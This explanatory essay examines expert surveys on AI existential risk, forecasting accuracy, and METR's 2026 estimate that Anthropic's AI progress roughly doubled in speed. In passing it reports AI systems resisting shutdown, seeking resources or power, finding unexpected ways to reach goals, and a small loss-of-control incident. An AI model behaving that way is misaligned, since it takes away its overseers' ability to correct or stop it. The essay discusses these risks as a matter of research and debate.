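In April 2026 *Nature* published an article by Elizabeth Gibney on whether the growing warnings of doom are realistic. Intelligibberish's write-up, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), concluded that the public discussion is "badly miscalibrated". The 3 percent appears to come from a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes this as the largest international survey of AI researchers so far.

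The answers show which concerns are most salient to people. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance at some unknown date, and who sees fake videos spreading today, will probably name the videos first. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. So around 40 percent of researchers can give a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance while hardly any of them name it first. Intelligibberish, in its headline, uses the second fact to deny the first. The London survey's response rate was also lower than Grace's, at about 4 percent by AI Impacts' account, so non-response is at least as much of a problem for it.

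Policy experts have different priorities. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts, the top concerns included job disruption, the erosion of democracy, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to regulate them.

### Two camps

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

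The camps are closer than they sound. Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The same expert might therefore sound worried in one interview and skeptical in another.

The experts disagreed partly about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Forty-two percent thought it was too far away to be worth worrying about, and they also tended to hold the other views of the "tool" camp. If some of them were calm because they thought it was far away, the fast progress since then should have worried them more.

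The experts also differed in what they knew. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals, or knew only the name. Only about ten of the 111 experts were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program, and only 10 percent of the people Field contacted responded. His survey is therefore better evidence of how opinions are related than of how many experts hold each one.

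### Experts beside the public

Researchers give lower odds of extinction than the public does. Americans in AI Impacts' test of arguments initially gave a median of 11 percent, compared with 5 percent among researchers on a very similar question.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the two groups more systematically. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat, and had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public each rate a random 15. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In judging how good or bad a scenario was overall, they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did.

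The experts expected more from AI and feared it less than the public did, whereas someone who heard only worried experts would guess the opposite. Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison found a similar gap in the United States, where 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Many of these experts earn their living from AI, which may explain part of the gap.

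### Whether the warnings represent the field

The 2023 extinction statement, which even people with low estimates of the risk could sign, was close to typical expert opinion. In Grace's survey, 70 percent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The pause letter was further from typical opinion. When researchers were asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current rate and 38 percent a faster rate.

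The experts the public hears most often are more worried than the field as a whole. Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20 percent is well above the median, though it is around the mean. Amodei has spoken of a "25 percent chance that things go really really badly", according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Only about one researcher in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more, although Amodei's phrase may cover more than extinction. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the median among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security was also 25 percent. One commenter pointed out that people who think powerful AI is far off, or who care most about present harms, are unlikely to attend such a summit.

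A warning that matches expert opinion can still alarm people more than its author meant. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab, a 10 percent chance of doom can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear the same figure from an aircraft maker's safety chief before takeoff. The number means the same thing in both places, so outsiders aren't misunderstanding it, but researchers have perhaps got used to it.

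### Forecasts of progress

Outsiders can check experts' predictions about the speed of AI progress, and recent errors have mostly been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its LEAP panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of one recent batch. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but that is unlikely to explain an error of about five years.

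The same institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 and checked the near-term predictions in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and subject experts 8.6 percent, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. The experts, who were also more worried about extinction by AI, were less wrong on this question. Among individuals, however, accuracy on the near-term questions was unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was.

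The errors have not always gone this way. Of 18 tasks that Grace's team asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 when asked again in 2022 and 2023. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but expected too little revenue for AI companies and too much public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a fuller analysis of the same exercise, says the exercise was partly meant to track whether events were following the path of *AI 2027*. People drawn to that question may have overestimated public concern because they assumed others would soon find it as pressing as they did.

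### What the pause letter feared

The signers of the March 2023 letter wrote that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that labs were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over every job, and eventually outsmart and replace humans.

The letter's signatories were right about the pace of progress, since later systems went far beyond GPT-4. Their fear about losing control has come true on a small scale, as in the Hugging Face incident. AI has not automated every job, and humans still run their own affairs. But the letter gave no dates for these larger dangers, so the events of the past three years can neither confirm nor refute its warnings about them. Those warnings therefore add little to the signatories' track record.

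### A measure of speed from inside a lab

By November 2026, there was evidence on the speed of AI progress that didn't depend on people's feelings about AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether AI is speeding up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

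The main calculation uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

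A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate has weaknesses. Benchmark scores measure performance on well-specified tasks with clear answers, and much real work isn't like that. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) dropped this qualification and said Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly". The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because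 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The unreleased models rule out the view that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, though Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for it.

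People who dismissed AI insiders' alarm as salesmanship were wrong, at least about the speed of progress. Amodei called progress "extremely fast" in September, when outsiders could not see the scores behind his remark. Mowshowitz asks why people were surprised in November by what insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops".

### The shortened forecasts

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, had been revising its dates all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than he had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

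Then METR published its assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure is easy to check. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

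Their simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their own model gave February 2027 after they adjusted it to fit METR's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from Anthropic and a single report was the main reason for the revision. With METR's figure for all developers, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 1.3, which would make the case for such a large revision much weaker. METR's later test results for public models, from Kinniment and colleagues, also point to rapid improvement, so there is little doubt about the direction.

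Like calmer experts, forecasters whom many people considered alarmist underestimated progress in 2026. They estimated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of their scenario, *AI 2027*, whose dates they had since pushed back.

### Being right about speed

None of this shows that worried experts are right about danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on the same day as its assessment, which found fast progress, and had the same access for both.

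AI researchers' views on progress and risk have also moved separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 percent, and the mean chance they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. ChatGPT and two famous open letters came out between the surveys. Some of the fall could reflect the wider range of conferences in the 2023 survey, though researchers from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 held much the same views as the rest.

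Lifland and colleagues follow their dates with a warning that companies "are not on track to align" an AI that can replace human researchers. If that is true, shorter timelines make it worse by leaving less time to fix it. But whether it is true depends on how well training and monitoring work, which benchmark scores don't measure. Their good record on *AI 2027* is a reason to take their next forecast of capabilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of alignment.

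Judging how accurate experts have been about AI's dangers would require predictions about how AI systems behave. Grace and colleagues collected some in 2023 by asking researchers how likely it was that leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Eighty-two percent thought it likely or very likely that the systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher considered less than 50% likely.
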